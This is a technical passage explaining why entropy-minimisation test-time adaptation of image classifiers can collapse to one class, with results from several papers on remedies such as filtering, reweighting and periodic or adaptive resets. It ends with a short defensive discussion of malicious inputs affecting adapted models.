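A network that predicts "geyser" with probability 1 for every image has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so this constant prediction is a global minimum of the loss. A network that predicts the correct class with probability 1 for every image has the same loss.

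Wang and colleagues recognised that minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most likely class. They relied on all the images in a batch sharing the parameters γ and β, which makes this solution harder to reach. But the network can still minimise the entropy of a whole batch by assigning every image to the same class with full confidence.

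A classifier with one adjustable number, a shift β added to every image's score, shows when training goes wrong. The logistic function turns each image's score s into the probability p of class A. The slope of the entropy with respect to s is −s · p(1 − p), so training, which lowers the entropy, pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Suppose clean images of class A score 2, clean images of class B score −2, and both are equally common. A corruption then adds the same amount to every score, and training can change only β.

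| Corruption adds | Scores of A and B | Upward pull from A | Downward pull from B | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and −2 | 0.210 | 0.210 | No change |
| 1 | 3 and −1 | 0.136 | 0.197 | Back to 2 and −2 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 and −0.5 | 0.100 | 0.118 | Back to 2 and −2 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 and −0.3 | 0.087 | 0.073 | Class A for every image |

Adaptation completely repairs the milder corruptions. In the last row, the classifier still gets every image right at the start, but the pull from class A is now slightly stronger. Class B's scores rise past zero and then add to the upward pull.

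The setting that classifies everything correctly has an average entropy of 0.365. It is only a local minimum, because the entropy from giving every input the same answer approaches zero as β grows. Training has to stay in this local minimum, since it is the good solution here.

Entropy training on clean images wouldn't fix the collapsed classifier. If β has reached 10 when the corruption ends, the scores are 12 and 8, and images from both classes still push β up slightly. Training on labelled images would fix it, because the ordinary loss has a steep slope wherever a confident answer is wrong.

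### From a small bias to collapse

Real networks show a similar split between mild and severe shifts. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on medical imaging but also includes tests on ImageNet-C. The table shows how often networks predicted one class before and after entropy training. The network for tissue slides had been trained on slides from a different hospital.

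| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation nearly removed the bias at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 the adapted network classified every slide as normal, including all those with tumours. In the fog test, the network already classified a quarter of the images as geysers, a class that made up 0.2% of them, perhaps because fog looks like steam.

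Nielen and colleagues attribute this to how the network groups images. Training separates the classes into clusters with boundaries between them. A shift pushes some clusters across a boundary, which stays fixed because Tent doesn't update the last layer. Images that lie close together receive similar gradients, so entropy training moves a merged cluster as a whole, deeper into the favoured class. The next step then starts with more biased predictions.

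Four examples can't establish that the initial bias causes the collapse, but the paper also tests a remedy aimed at the bias. The remedy divides each image's entropy by the share of predictions that the image's predicted class receives. If 85% of predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumour", each tumour prediction gets 5.7 times the weight of a normal one. Averaged over the hospital pairs, accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the reweighting. Accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial share of the pairs with Tent, but on none with the reweighting.

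The reweighting assumes that the classes are about equally common. In a screening programme where 85% of slides really are normal, it would still give tumour predictions the extra weight. It also worked less well when images arrived one class at a time. Its default setting then raised a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to only 42.2%, compared with 64.4% when the classes were mixed.

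### Long streams of changing images

A short test can miss the collapse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one slowly fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They chose the mix to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%, which gives three levels of difficulty.

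They call a network collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network, which is a looser criterion than requiring it to give the same answer for every image. The table shows the average accuracy over nine streams at each level.

| Method, ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
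| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Periodic reset | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent, CoTTA and three other methods (RPL, SLR and CPL) performed worse than the unadapted network at every level, even though CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step. ETA, which skips uncertain images and those that resemble earlier ones, performed worse at two levels, although it had not declined on the shorter benchmark. Recalculating μ and σ performed better than the unadapted network at every level. It involves no gradient steps, so damage to the weights can't build up.

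EATA is ETA with an added penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. It worked with ResNet-50 but not with every network. A vision transformer's accuracy on the medium streams was 42.0% without adaptation and 38.5% with EATA, and a stronger penalty lowered it further.

The danger also depends on the task. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 1,000, Tent processed 100 million images without collapsing.

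Press and colleagues studied the cause in a model with two-dimensional data. Two clouds of points, one for each class, lie side by side. The shift rotates them slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the classes. The classifier normalises the two inputs and combines them with fixed weights, and entropy training can change only the scale applied to each input.

With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. With stronger noise, it rises at first, but as training continues, the network starts to rely on the noisy direction. The points are widely spread in that direction, so using it produces large scores and confident predictions that are mostly unrelated to the true class.

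Here the network ends up guessing confidently, rather than repeating one answer as in the failure that Nielen and colleagues describe. The data is centred and the classifier has no bias term, so it must keep dividing its answers evenly between the classes. Both failures are compatible with low entropy, and balancing the predicted classes alone wouldn't prevent this one.

The model also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing. The weights of a real ResNet-50 did grow, but this became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it cannot serve as an early warning.

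### The periodic reset

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Press and colleagues propose, which is to run ETA but restore the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. This method doesn't need to detect a collapse, because each reset undoes any damage.

Resetting does little harm here because the network adapts quickly. On each corruption used to tune the method, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, a fifth of the way to the next reset. In a tuning test, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 steps (46.4%), but it dropped to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps.

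A reset can't guarantee that adaptation helps between resets. On the hardest streams, one transformer had 9.3% accuracy without adaptation and 8.0% with adaptation and the periodic reset.

### Mixed, small and lopsided batches

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified three ordinary conditions that make adaptation harmful: several kinds of corruption at once, very small batches, and batches dominated by a few classes. All three distort the μ and σ that batch normalisation calculates. For example, if every image in a batch shows a cat, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what distinguishes the images as cats.

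Group and layer normalisation avoid this because they calculate μ and σ within each image. The table gives accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions. SAR is the method that Niu and colleagues propose.

| Normalisation and method | No adaptation | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch, Tent | 18.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, group, Tent | 30.6% | 13.4% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
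| ResNet-50, group, SAR | 30.6% | 38.3% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Transformer, layer, Tent | 29.9% | 16.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Transformer, layer, SAR | 29.9% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

Changing the normalisation made Tent much less fragile, but it could still collapse. In one run that collapsed, the gradient suddenly grew as the collapse began and then shrank almost to zero, as one would expect when the network is close to giving every image the same answer with complete confidence. The early jump suggested that a few images with very large gradients were causing the collapse.

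SAR therefore doesn't update the network on images whose prediction entropy is above 0.4 × log 1,000, or about 2.76 nats, though the network still classifies them. For example, the network learns from an image if it gives one class a probability of 70% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes, but not if it gives that class only 60%.

Some images with large gradients pass the filter, so SAR also moves the weights towards flat regions of the loss surface, where a bad update does less harm. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the entropy most, calculates the gradient there, then returns to the starting weights and updates them with that gradient. As a last resort, it restores the original γ and β when the average entropy falls low enough to suggest a problem.

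On the transformer, with images arriving one class at a time, the filter raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the search for flat regions raised it to 54.5%, and the reset raised it to 58.2%. Nearly all of the gain from the reset came from snow and frost, where accuracy had fallen to about 20%. The filter couldn't have helped there once the network had collapsed, because a collapsed network makes high-confidence predictions for every image, so the filter lets them all through.

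Gradient clipping worked for the single ReLU unit in the first section but did poorly here, because a cap low enough to prevent the collapse also prevented most of the useful learning.

### Later remedies

*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) presents a method that makes it harder for a network to become confident too quickly. The method masks growing portions of each image, starting with the parts that a vision transformer attends to most. It trains predictions for heavily masked images to match those for less masked ones, and it also requires the entropy of the predictions to rise as more of the image is masked.

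On a sequence of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, this gave an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 55.8% without adaptation, 51.0% for Tent and 45.2% for SAR. But training can still stop at the constant answer. If the network gives every version of an image the same certain answer, the predictions already match and their entropy can't go any lower, so neither part of the loss has a gradient to move the network away.

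Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, check for collapse using the network's internal features. They average these features over many classes and have the last layer classify the result. In a healthy network, this prediction should be uncertain, and growing confidence in one class was an early sign of collapse. Adding penalties for this bias and for redundant features improved on SAR by 21.9 points in one long test with imbalanced classes.

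Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset layers of the network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, their method averages the network's scores, turns the averages into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are. If this concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, with more layers reset when the excess is larger. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier images back towards their previous values.

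The table gives a vision transformer's accuracy with several remedies on the long streams. One remedy, ROID, keeps blending the original weights into the current ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| ETA, periodic reset | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| ETA, adaptive reset | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% |
| Ranked entropy | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
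| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID, periodic reset | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID, adaptive reset | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

Ranked entropy was clearly the best method on the easy and medium streams, but on the hard ones it did worse than the unadapted network, and its results varied widely between streams. Both kinds of reset did much better than the unadapted network at every difficulty level. For this transformer, the adaptive reset beat the periodic one by about 0.5 to 2.5 points.

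The paper's headline gain of 44.12% is larger because it is the relative increase in ResNet-50's accuracy on the hard streams, from 15.4% to 22.2%. Accuracy figures also depend on the implementation. Lim and colleagues measured 0.8% accuracy for EATA with ResNet-50 on the hard streams, whereas Press and colleagues had measured 8.7%.

### What a reset throws away

A full reset removes useful learning along with the damage. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each periodic reset on the hard streams. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40% lowered it, by 11.6 points. After a harmful reset, the network took 214 batches on average to recover, more than a fifth of the interval between resets. With the adaptive method, harmful resets lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the network recovered in 32 batches.

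By these figures, a periodic reset immediately lowers accuracy by about two points on average. Resetting is still worthwhile on these streams, because ETA with ResNet-50 averaged 0.3% without resets and 9.8% with them.

The loss matters more when the same conditions return. In another test, four corruptions repeated in a cycle 20 times.

| Method, ResNet-50 | First cycle | Twentieth cycle |
|---|---|---|
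| ROID | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| ROID, periodic reset | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| ROID, adaptive reset | 35.7% | 43.0% |

The periodic reset prevented nearly all the improvement that ROID otherwise made with practice. ROID wasn't collapsing in this test, so regular resets had little benefit. The adaptive version did improve with practice, but it increased processing time per batch from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds and has more settings to tune.

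The adaptive reset also has to infer a collapse from the predictions, and a long run of similar images can look much like a collapse. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and sometimes helped, because they interrupted biased updates. A fixed schedule is still useful for a system that nobody watches closely, because it limits the damage even from a collapse the detector would miss. The two could be combined, with a rare full reset as a backstop.

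### Malicious inputs

In a network that adapts, a malicious input can change the answers other people receive, whereas an ordinary adversarial example affects only the answer to that input.

Batch normalisation is one way for disruptive inputs to affect the other inputs in a batch. Suppose an attacker supplies 8 of the 64 images in a batch, and in some channel each lies four standard deviations above the mean of the other 56. The batch mean rises by half a standard deviation and the batch standard deviation grows by about 60%, which changes the normalised values of the other 56 images. This happens before any weight update and doesn't carry over to the next batch. Group and layer normalisation prevent it.

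The other route is through the gradient, and its effects can outlast the attack. In the classifier with one adjustable shift, the attacker only has to push β past the point where the two pulls balance, at a total shift of about 1.6. After that, updates on ordinary images complete the collapse. An entropy filter offers little protection, since an attacker can choose images that the network confidently misclassifies.

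Resets limit how long such damage lasts, but an attacker can repeat the attack after each reset. Keeping images from untrusted sources out of the updates is safer, and the network can still classify those images without learning from them. None of the benchmarks above includes an attacker, so their results don't show how well the remedies would work against one.
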